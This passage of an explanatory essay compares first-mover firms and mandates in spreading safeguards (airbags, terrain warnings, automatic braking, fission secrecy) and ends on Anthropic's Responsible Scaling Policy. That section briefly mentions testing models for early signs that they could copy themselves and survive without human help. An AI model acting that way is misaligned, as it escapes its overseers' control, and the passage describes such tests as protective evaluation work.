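The FAA has also given Boeing back part of the authority it withdrew. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly, for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) says that its inspections and Boeing's produced comparable results, and Boeing took over the task again for both aircraft on 20 July 2026. These certificates concern the quality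 of individual aircraft, whereas the problem with MCAS was in the approval of a design. Quality had been a problem too. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the limit had risen to 47 by summer 2026.

The FAA has overseen new designs more closely. It approved the smallest version, the MAX 7, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The agency said in a statement that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts.

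Congress had argued over the alerts. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner without a modern system that sorts warnings by urgency, and the FAA had exempted the MAX from the requirement to have one, partly because of the expense. The 2020 law barred the FAA from approving any more airliners without such a system after December 2022. The MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10 missed that deadline, and Boeing asked for relief, arguing that pilots would be safer if all versions had the same cockpit. Congress agreed, provided that the whole MAX fleet received other improvements, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data, within three years of the MAX 10's approval. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the FAA approved the MAX 10 in October 2026, which put those requirements into effect.

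## Does the first firm or the later mandate protect people? Airbags, automatic braking and terrain warnings

Firms are often already selling a safeguard by the time lawmakers require it, so both the first firm and the mandate may deserve credit for the lives it saves. Four dates help to divide that credit: when somebody had a working version, when customers could first buy it, when the law required it, and when nearly all new products had it. If few people had the safeguard before the law required it, the first firm protected few people directly, though it may have supplied the evidence that made the law possible.

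### Airbags

An airbag is a cushion that inflates within a few hundredths of a second when a sensor detects a severe crash. Inventors in the United States and Germany patented the idea in the early 1950s, but they had no sensor that was fast enough and no safe way to fill the bag in time. By the late 1960s suppliers had solved both problems well enough for carmakers to begin testing.

GM, which had resisted seat belts in the 1950s, was the first to sell cars with airbags. In 1973 it built about 1,000 Chevrolets with them for fleet customers, and starting with the 1974 models it offered them as an option on some larger Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles. It had prepared to make 100,000 a year, but it sold about 10,000 in total and stopped after the 1976 models. GM concluded that customers didn't want airbags, while its critics said dealers had hardly tried to sell them.

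These cars protected very few people. In the mid-1970s, between two and three people a year died for every 10,000 cars on American roads. About half of such deaths occur in frontal crashes, and Kahane estimates that an airbag alone prevents about a quarter of those. The airbags in GM's 10,000 cars would have saved about one life every three years. That is far too few to detect statistically, so the cars couldn't prove that airbags save lives. They did show that a large company could build airbags into ordinary cars and that the bags worked in real crashes.

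#### State Farm and the Supreme Court

Federal regulators had proposed in 1969 to require "passive restraints", such as airbags or belts that fasten themselves, which protect people without their having to do anything. The 1970 rule set a deadline in 1973, which regulators moved in 1972 to August 1975. Until then, carmakers could instead fit a device that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most did, and drivers hated the device so much that in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it.

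In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, suspended the requirement for passive restraints. He thought the technology was ready but feared another revolt, so he proposed a trial in up to 500,000 cars. With airbags in all 500,000, the trial would have saved about 15 lives a year, an effect researchers could have measured within a few years. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and in 1977 ordered passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in October 1981, before any carmaker had to comply.

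Officials had cancelled the rule because carmakers planned to meet it almost entirely with automatic belts that owners could detach. State Farm, a large car insurer, and an association of other insurers sued. In June 1983 the Supreme Court wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost". It held that the carmakers' plan did not justify giving up on airbags, since the regulator had not considered requiring airbags alone.

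In July 1984 a new secretary, Elizabeth Dole, restored the requirement, which would cover all new cars by the 1990 model year. She offered to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population made people wear seat belts by April 1989. Carmakers then paid for a national campaign for such laws. New York passed its law in July 1984, too early to be a response to the campaign, but many other states followed. Too few of their laws met Dole's conditions, so the carmakers had to fit passive restraints anyway.

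The lawsuit may therefore have saved more lives at first through seat belts than through airbags. By Kahane's count, belts saved about 6,500 more people in 1988 than in 1984. If the carmakers' campaign caused even a fifth of that increase, it saved about 1,300 lives in 1988, when hardly any cars had airbags.

#### Chrysler

Most carmakers met Dole's rule with automatic belts, which were cheaper than airbags. Mercedes-Benz had sold airbags in Germany since 1981, and Ford had put them in several thousand cars for the American government. But Chrysler, whose chairman Lee Iacocca had opposed airbags for years, began making driver airbags standard in 1988, and by the 1990 model year every car it built in the United States had one.

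The rule required Chrysler to install some kind of passive restraint, but Chrysler chose the more expensive kind, advertised it, and put it in enough cars for the public to see the results. In March 1990 two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers survived. In December 1991 Congress required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

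Frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017, according to the official estimate, fewer than a tenth of them before the 1997 deadline. State Farm was probably the hardest of the three companies to replace. Without its lawsuit, the government might well have left the rule cancelled, and Chrysler would then have had no requirement to meet. GM had stopped selling its airbag cars more than a decade before airbags began to spread.

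The federal rules also did some harm. Airbags had to protect an adult who wasn't wearing a belt, so manufacturers made them inflate with great force. Between 1990 and 2008, airbags killed more than 290 people, many of them children, in low-speed crashes. Kahane reviews later remedies, including a redesign in 1998 and 1999, switches that turn off the passenger's airbag in pickups, and systems that automatically keep it from inflating.

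### Warning pilots about the ground

Qualified crews used to regularly fly working airliners into mountains or the sea without realizing they were about to crash. The industry calls this controlled flight into terrain. In the late 1960s Don Bateman, an engineer at an avionics supplier that later became part of Honeywell, began developing a device to prevent it.

Bateman's ground proximity warning system used the radio altimeter, which measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. A voice warned the pilots if that height was shrinking too fast. The system also warned them if they lost height after take-off, came too low without setting the aircraft up to land, or sank below the radio beam that guides them to the runway.

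On 1 December 1974, snow in Washington led the crew of TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles airport. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, an account of the crash, they descended to 1,800 feet about 40 miles out, where the minimum safe altitude was 3,400 feet. The captain noticed the higher figure on the chart, but the crew decided it didn't apply because a controller had cleared them for the approach. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Like most airliners then, it had no ground proximity warning system.

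The FAA issued a rule requiring the device on 18 December, 17 days after the crash. The crash probably hastened a rule that was already being prepared, though the account of the crash presents the rule as a response to it. Seventeen days is hardly enough time to write a rule from scratch, and the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) traces this one to studies that began in the early 1970s and to recommendations from accident investigators.

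Airlines had until December 1975 to install ground proximity warning systems. According to the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, their trade association asked for more time, and the agency set up a procedure for extensions. All the major airlines had the device by the end of 1976. The mandate thus took it from a minority of airliners to nearly all of them in about two years.

#### Adding a map

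The first version could only measure the distance to the ground directly below. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 420 feet a second, 2,000 feet above a plain. If it meets a slope that rises one foot for every four feet forward, its height above the ground shrinks by 105 feet a second, and it hits the slope after 19 seconds. If the slope rises one foot for every foot forward, the crew has less than five seconds. The device also gave little protection once the crew had set up the aircraft to land, because it had to ignore the approaching ground.

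Bateman's solution was to store a map of the world's terrain in the device and use satellite navigation to locate the aircraft on it. The device could then check the terrain ahead, warn the crew much earlier and show high ground on a screen. Some governments would not share their terrain data. According to Aviation Week's *Don Bateman, ‘Father’ Of Terrain Awareness Warning Systems, Dies At 91*, he hired college students to search German maps from the First World War.

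In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. The plane had the older warning device, which sounded too late for the crew to climb clear. The enhanced version came out in 1996, so Bateman's team must have been working on it well before the crash. Accident investigators asked the FAA to test the new device and, if it worked, to require it. Government researchers studied crashes from 1985 to 1995 and found that the new device could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of them.

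In March 2000 the FAA made enhanced terrain warning systems compulsory on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats. Operators had until March 2005 to comply, according to the National Business Aviation Association's guide *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*. The large airlines had already announced in 1997 that they would fit the systems, so the mandate probably mattered more for smaller aircraft. Of 44 private and business aircraft crashes that the researchers studied, 33 involved turboprops. The FAA had exempted small turboprops in 1978 because experts thought their pilots could pull up quickly enough.

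Skydivers and the companies that fly them also sent 254 form letters about the new rule. The FAA agreed that aircraft that stay near their home airfield in clear weather did not need the device. It refused a similar request from Federal Express for cargo aircraft.

#### How much the devices achieved

The FAA credits the two devices with helping to reduce these crashes from one in three million flights to less than one in 20 million, a fall of about 85 percent. Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman* reports a fall from 1.5 per million departures in the 1960s to 0.15 in 2015, or 90 percent. The starting rates differ by more than a factor of four, presumably because they cover different years or airlines, but the percentage falls are similar.

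Other changes the FAA made after the TWA crash also contributed. It gave controllers an alarm for aircraft that were too low, changed what controllers told pilots, and made the charts clearer. The best evidence for the enhanced device is the record of the aircraft that had it. Hop Potter of the FAA reported in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (2006) that no American-registered aircraft with the device had crashed by flying into terrain. One did in 2013, when a UPS cargo jet hit a hillside just short of the runway in Birmingham, Alabama, and both pilots died.

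Bateman's team was clearly first, but how many years ahead it was is less clear. Within a few years of the 2000 rule, two smaller companies, Universal Avionics and Sandel, had rival devices, and Honeywell sued both over its patents. They may have been following Bateman or responding to a market the mandate had created. Even a short lead could have mattered a great deal for the first version, since the FAA could hardly have ordered airlines in 1974 to fit a device that nobody was making.

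### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash, and brakes if the driver doesn't. Honda sold a car with it in Japan in 2003. In 2008 Volvo made a simpler system standard on one of its models. That system worked only at speeds up to 19 miles an hour.

Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, used police reports from 22 American states to measure the effect of the early systems. Low-speed automatic braking of the kind Volvo sold reduced crashes into the car in front by 43 percent. A warning alone reduced them by 27 percent, and a warning combined with automatic braking that worked at higher speeds by 50 percent.

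Cicchino worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In September 2015 IIHS and NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, challenged carmakers to make automatic braking standard. Twenty companies with more than 99 percent of the American market had agreed by March 2016. They promised to fit it to at least 95 percent of their cars and lighter trucks in the production year beginning in September 2022, and to include heavier pickups and vans three years later.

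The required performance was modest. In tests at 12 and 25 miles an hour, the system had to cut the car's speed by 10 miles an hour in one test or by 5 miles an hour in both. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, said the standard was so low that it would save few lives, if any, according to the Associated Press' *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016).

#### Who kept the promise

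All 20 did. Ten had reached 95 percent by August 2020, when five were still below half, as IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reports. Fifteen had done so by August 2022, and the last five finished within the following year, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Progress was uneven:

| Carmaker | Share of 2017 vehicles with automatic braking | Share in the year to August 2022 | Share in the year to August 2023 |
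|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 58% | 99% | 99% |
| General Motors | 20% | 73% | 98% |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6% | 96% | 96% |
| Ford | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0% | 75% | 99% |
| Porsche | 0% | 70% | 96% |

The late jumps suggest that the promise affected what the slower companies did. Stellantis went from 43 to 96 percent in one year, and GM, Jaguar Land Rover and Porsche each gained about 25 points just before their deadline. Growing customer demand would more likely have produced a steady rise. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA's later rule on braking, reports that two earlier safeguards, electronic stability control and rear visibility systems, reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while the government included them in its consumer ratings but did not require them. If automatic braking would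 have stalled at a similar level, the promise added about 25 percentage points.

The promise, like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, carried no legal penalty. But it set a numerical target that outsiders could check, and IIHS published each company's progress every year. Nearly every competitor had also signed, so no company had to bear the cost alone.

Some companies used the averages to their advantage. In 2023 GM met the target for its whole range even though only 6 percent of its heavier pickups and vans had automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that Stellantis, the last company to meet the second deadline, fitted automatic braking to all of its heavier vehicles in the year to August 2026.

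#### What the crash studies found

The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles and police reports from 16 states. The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they used the number of times it had been hit from behind as a substitute, since a car's own automatic brakes should make little difference to that. If cars without automatic braking run into the car in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so only 51 times, automatic braking has prevented 49 percent of such crashes.

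After adjusting for drivers' ages, the weather and other differences, the researchers found a reduction of 49.1 percent in all such crashes and 41.8 percent in those that killed or seriously injured somebody. Newer systems worked better, with the overall reduction rising from 45.5 percent for 2015 to 2017 models to 51.6 percent for 2021 to 2023 models. But systems that detect pedestrians prevented only 8.5 percent of crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users. The researchers didn't know whether drivers had switched the systems off, so a system that is always on may do better.

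Cars that only just met the 2016 standard might well have saved few lives, so Ditlow's prediction may be less wrong than it looks. Many carmakers fitted much better automatic brakes than they had promised. IIHS gave them a reason to by adding a pedestrian test in 2019 and a higher-speed vehicle-to-vehicle test in 2024.

#### The stricter rule

In 2016 NHTSA estimated that carmakers' promise would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than regulation could. The promise may also have delayed regulation. In January 2017 NHTSA rejected a petition from safety groups for a mandate, partly because of the promise. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule requiring automatic braking, and NHTSA issued it in 2024.

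The rule requires far more than the promise did. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, and must detect pedestrians in the dark, when 77 percent of pedestrian deaths occur. The promise's tests went no faster than 25 miles an hour, and NHTSA said the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above that speed. It expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries each year.

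The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. It had reported in 2024 that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid collisions at speeds above those in its existing tests, but in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* it said that 2025 models still had trouble at high speed and in poor light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the extension "an unnecessary delay". The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

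### How much came before the mandate

The table gives American dates, except for the first sale of automatic braking, which was in Japan. Bateman's two devices have separate rows because each had its own mandate.

| Safeguard | First working version | First sale | Mandate issued and in force | On nearly all new vehicles or large airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags | Late 1960s | 1973 | 1991, in force 1997 | 1997 |
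| First terrain warning | About 1970 | Early 1970s | 1974, in force 1975 with extensions | 1976 |
| Terrain warning with a map | Mid-1990s | 1996 | 2000, in force 2005 | 2005 |
| Automatic braking | 1990s | 2003 | 2024, in force 2029 or 2031 | 2023 |

In both terrain cases, the first firm supplied the proof the rule-maker needed. Airbags are a weaker example, because GM's cars showed that the device worked but also gave opponents of airbags a sales failure to cite. The large-scale proof came from Chrysler and others in the late 1980s. With automatic braking, Volvo and other early sellers supplied the evidence for the promise, and the cars built under the promise then gave NHTSA grounds for a stricter rule. Three of the four cases are therefore clear examples, though the first firm did not produce most of the studies in any of those three.

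The share of the benefit that came before the mandate varied much more. For airbags it was under a tenth. For the first terrain warning system it was probably also small, because most airliners still lacked the device when the FAA required it. The large airlines had begun to fit the enhanced version before they had to.

Most of the benefit of automatic braking will probably have come without a mandate. Rear-end crashes in the United States killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000 in 2019. If every car had automatic braking as good as the systems that PARTS studied, and deaths and injuries fell in proportion to crashes, the technology would prevent about 750 of those deaths and 280,000 of those injuries a year. NHTSA estimates that the stricter rule would save about half as many lives and prevent less than a tenth as many injuries. The comparison assumes that NHTSA counted only what the rule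 adds to existing equipment, as such estimates normally do.

Mandates for equipment that airlines could already buy took effect fairly quickly. Both terrain warning rules were in force within five years. By contrast, regulators first set a deadline for passive restraints in 1970, before GM had sold any airbags to the public, and carmakers did not have to fit the restraints in all their cars until the 1990 models. The automatic braking rule also requires more than many current cars can do, and its deadline may now slip to seven years after NHTSA issued it. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and carmakers fought harder than airlines did. But a firm that sells a demanding safeguard early can take away its competitors' best argument for delay, which is that nobody can build it yet.

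## Are the known cases a fair sample?

In three of the four cases just described, the first firm clearly supplied the proof that a rule-maker needed. Even if these four were a random sample of all safeguards, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the histories include these cases because they were already well known, so they are not a random sample.

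A famous case can prove that something is possible. WhatsApp's encryption, for example, proves that one company can move far ahead of its industry. But another company can't use that case to work out whether its own safeguard has a one in two or a one in fifty chance of spreading. For that, it would need to know how many safeguards nobody copied, and few people write about those.

### How cases become known

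Companies publicize their own successes, as Volvo does with its claim that its seat belt has saved a million lives. Much of the detail about the belt comes from Volvo's own engineer. This probably leads people to give first movers too much credit in each case. Historians can add to this bias. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted in 2014, Wellerstein, who studies nuclear secrecy, says writers on the atomic bomb are easily drawn into emphasizing individuals because it makes a better story.

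People also forget safeguards that failed to spread. Suppose 100 companies each introduce a safeguard, and rivals copy 20 of them. If people remember 80 percent of the successes and 10 percent of the failures, a historian will find 16 successes and 8 failures, and conclude that two-thirds of safeguards spread when only a fifth did. The known cases therefore probably overstate a first mover's chance of being copied. But people do remember some failures that are useful to them. Carmakers remembered Ford's 1956 campaign for years because it gave them a reason not to advertise safety.

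Disasters are better documented than restraint because they lead to inquiries. Congress investigated the 737 MAX at length, but a company that drops a dangerous product before anyone hears of it usually leaves no record. The known cases therefore probably include too many firms that made a technology more dangerous and too few that made it safer by holding back, which makes single organizations look less helpful than they are. However, some of the unrecorded restraint presumably achieved nothing because a rival soon sold the same product.

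### Szilard and the secrecy of fission

One case of quiet restraint is well documented. In 1939 and 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, campaigned to keep research on nuclear fission from Germany. More than three decades later, Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the campaign from private papers and interviews.

Szilard began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one atom make other atoms release more neutrons. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Leading physicists thought his scheme wouldn't work. They were right about the mechanisms he had in mind, which didn't include fission because nobody yet knew that uranium atoms could split. Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". If nobody had discovered fission, the patent would probably be forgotten, like the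 warnings of other people whose fears came to nothing.

#### The first attempt

Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he heard about fission. A chain reaction would be possible if each split atom released more than one neutron on average, so he wanted physicists to keep quiet about how many were released. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, to say he might later cable a proposal for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and didn't mention secrecy.

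By mid-March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons, and the French had published the result. The Columbia group sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. A few days later, after a long argument, Fermi agreed to ask the journal to hold them. Szilard and his friends then won support from physicists in Britain, Niels Bohr of Denmark, a rival group in Washington and the journal's editor. But in early April Joliot cabled that he was going to publish.

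His team had several reasons. They believed in open science and doubted that anyone could keep the papers from Germany. A news report had wrongly implied that Americans had already published the key finding. They also expected somebody else to break the agreement, and they would then lose the credit and perhaps the money for their work on nuclear power. This was a collective action problem. The French had little reason to trust the other side, because as far as they knew, only two refugees loosely attached to Columbia were behind the plan. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing.

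On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. One laboratory's refusal had ended the agreement, but secrecy could have hidden only the numbers, not the idea of a bomb. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that it was common knowledge in 1939 that fission had brought a bomb closer.

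#### What the journals changed

Szilard tried again after the war began. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a reactor and asked the journal not to print it. That spring, Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so they split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague, also asked. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that suggested a route to plutonium, which became the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb.

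Szilard could not reach everyone in this way. In June the *Physical Review* published a paper describing the first step towards plutonium, by two Berkeley physicists who had missed its significance. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had found a better method. He chaired a small committee of the National Research Council and, on his own initiative, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let harmless papers through and held back the rest. It expected to publish those later with their original dates, so authors would lose less by waiting. Within a few weeks this system covered all American fission research, with no government involvement.

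The editors' cooperation largely solved the problem that had defeated Szilard in 1939, because an American physicist could no longer get ahead by publishing while others kept quiet. The war had also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Wellerstein describes a gradual change from this self-censorship to government secrecy and then, by 1943, to military secrecy. Breit may therefore have brought secrecy forward by only a year or two, but Fermi's and Turner's results came at the start of that period.

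#### Did it slow Germany?

Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure for neutron absorption in carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the absorption in graphite and concluded that carbon was unsuitable as a reactor moderator. The Germans turned to heavy water and never had enough of it. They would have learned from Fermi's figure that carbon itself was not the problem.

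Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give a good reason to doubt this. They used modern data to recalculate the wartime measurements in millibarns, a unit for how readily an atom captures neutrons. The value is 3.2 for pure carbon, 4.1 for the best American graphite and 7.7 for Bothe's graphite. The impurities in the German graphite therefore captured about five times as many neutrons as those in the American (4.5 against 0.9). The main cause was boron, which the furnaces of the time could not remove. The Americans could make graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while German manufacturers had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. Germany therefore had much of the knowledge but lacked pure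 enough coke, and Fermi's figure could at most have encouraged a search for it.

*New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a study Katja Grace did for it, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. If Germany could not have built a bomb before its defeat in 1945 anyway, an extra year's delay prevented no harm. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, mainly because it led to lasting institutions of secrecy. He doubts that the better-known letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt changed when the bomb was built, and gives more weight to a 1941 British report.

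### Surveys with a stated method

A few researchers have tried to survey the record more systematically. For a summer project, a fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, looked for cases in which private actors had coordinated to reduce a technology's risks with little help from governments or standards bodies. The fellow found 20 candidates by searching the internet, skimming the literature and asking colleagues, and spent one to two hours on each. The fellow scored each case 1, 3 or 5 on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it concerned harm to third parties, and whether it involved a technology. The first and last criteria counted double.

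Six cases resembled AI closely enough, and had left enough information, for further study. The fellow judged two of them the most successful, the physicists' secrecy and the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Five conditions seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- People can already see the danger.
- The government seems likely to step in if nobody else acts.
- The field is small.
- Gatekeepers help, such as journals or large customers. Drug companies, for example, pressed the makers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.
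- Well-known scientists give their support.

The physicists met four of these. The threat of regulation was missing, and an American admiral even suggested that they censor themselves.

The fellow acknowledged that the ratings were subjective, that the cases were few and mostly from biotechnology, and that the search for distinct efforts had probably missed industries where self-governance grew gradually. The fellow was also not a historian and was wary of inferring causes from historical accounts. A planned score for how far the participants' interests conflicted was dropped because an hour's research was not enough to judge it. The survey is therefore weakest on competition, which matters most to people who think incentives determine the outcome. It is still more useful than a list of successes because it includes failures in nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

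AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had acted on a severe and complex problem at least a decade ahead, with little scientific support or feedback. One researcher at the group, which studies the future of AI, spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads. The scores, out of 10, depended mostly on how early people acted and how little feedback they had. Szilard, included for comparison, scored 7.24. The highest score among the new cases was 7.11, for early action on antibiotic resistance, which Alexander Fleming had warned about in 1945. The average was 5.6.

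The survey found no clear new example, though it identified six cases worth a closer look. The scores were so uncertain that more than half the cases had a plausible maximum above Szilard's score. The scale also measures foresight, not success. Clair Patterson, a scientist who fought leaded petrol, scored only 3.74 because the harm had already begun, but that is no reason to leave him out of a study of individual influence.

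AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* also collects cases, looking for actors who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. By October 2023 it had investigated three cases (geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines) and listed 11 more as plausible, according to *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. The project includes only cases of restraint, so its list can't show how often people give in to temptation.

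AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives much of the credit for restraint to social norms, often backed by regulation, and says that memorable disasters may have shaped opinion for decades. It also suggests that individual scientists can have a large influence early on, though in the case of geoengineering that influence weakened restraint. After the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. The main doubt about all three cases is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the technology. Faster vaccine trials, for example, might have been worth trillions of dollars to society, but it isn't clear how much of that a drug company could have kept.

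Vermeer selected cases differently, choosing four technologies to compare with AI mainly because influential people already cited them as models for governing it, and partly because they differ from one another. Encryption, for example, is easy to develop and gives governments little to control, unlike nuclear technology, which is hard to develop and depends on materials they can track. The selection makes sense for testing popular analogies, and it includes a failure, the American attempt to control encryption. But the cases are whole systems of governance, so they can't show how often a single organization succeeds.

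More studies of the same events don't add cases to the sample. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, searched several databases by keyword and found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. That is a systematic sample of what scholars have written, but all 43 works draw on the history of one technology.

### What a better sample would be

A better study would cover every major safeguard in one industry. For American cars, researchers could list every safety device that any manufacturer offered between 1950 and 1990. Old sales brochures and option lists would be a good source, because companies printed them before anyone knew which devices would last. For each device, they would record who sold it first, whether rivals were already working on it, and what share of new cars had it each year. They would also need to record when regulators first proposed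 requiring it, since carmakers may act years before a rule takes effect.

If 30 of 40 devices spread before a mandate was expected, the likely range for the true rate would be about 59 to 87 percent, much narrower than the range from four cases. The dates would show which cases were worth pursuing in company archives, though they wouldn't prove influence on their own.

Some of the evidence on voluntary programmes comes close to being a fair sample. The companies in King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care and in IIHS's reports on automatic braking were not chosen for their outcomes. These sources are therefore better evidence of how firms usually behave than the famous cases are, although each covers only one programme.

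Cases of restraint would still be hard to count. Researchers could pick companies at random and search their meeting minutes for products abandoned as too dangerous, but they would need permission, and the companies that agreed would probably be those with the least to hide.

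## How far one AI company's safety framework has spread

It is easier to count who copied an AI company's frontier safety framework than who copied most car safety devices. Companies publish these frameworks with dates, and 20 companies have publicly promised to write one, so there is a record of which companies followed and which lagged behind.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. It hoped to start a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts a safeguard, its rivals have a reason to match it, and the practice becomes an industry standard or a law. Anthropic (2026) describes companies in such a race as "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in 2025 that within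 a few months "the other companies all followed suit", and added that Anthropic sometimes follows them.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes how a safeguard can spread without a new law. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. Once several companies adopt a safeguard, the others may have to match it or risk paying damages. Wildeford also warns that voluntary promises face a collective action problem.

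### How the policy worked

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it completed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic described a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

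Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and even a government could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone could use the model, including Anthropic's own staff, experts had to try and fail to get its help in causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic couldn't meet these requirements in time, it would pause training or delay the release. It did not define level 4, but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

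A model could become dangerous between two tests, so the policy included a margin. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to raise the alarm at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If the alarm is at 1 and the danger at 6, a model that raises no alarm at just under 1 gets its next test at just under 4, still a third below the danger point.

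Anthropic could not measure the sixfold margin as well as its safety policy assumed. In an October 2024 review, included in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), it acknowledged that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin. Some tests also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one round was three days late. Anthropic judged that these problems had created minimal risk at most.

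#### METR's part

Much of the design came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. When Anthropic announced the policy, it credited the group with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that had inspired its own. A week later the group published its proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which credits much of the thinking to the researcher Paul Christiano. It asks a company to answer five questions:

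- Which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue?
- What protections does the company need to contain the risks?
- How will it test for early warning signs?
- Will it pause if it can't improve its protections in time?
- How can outsiders tell whether it is keeping its word?

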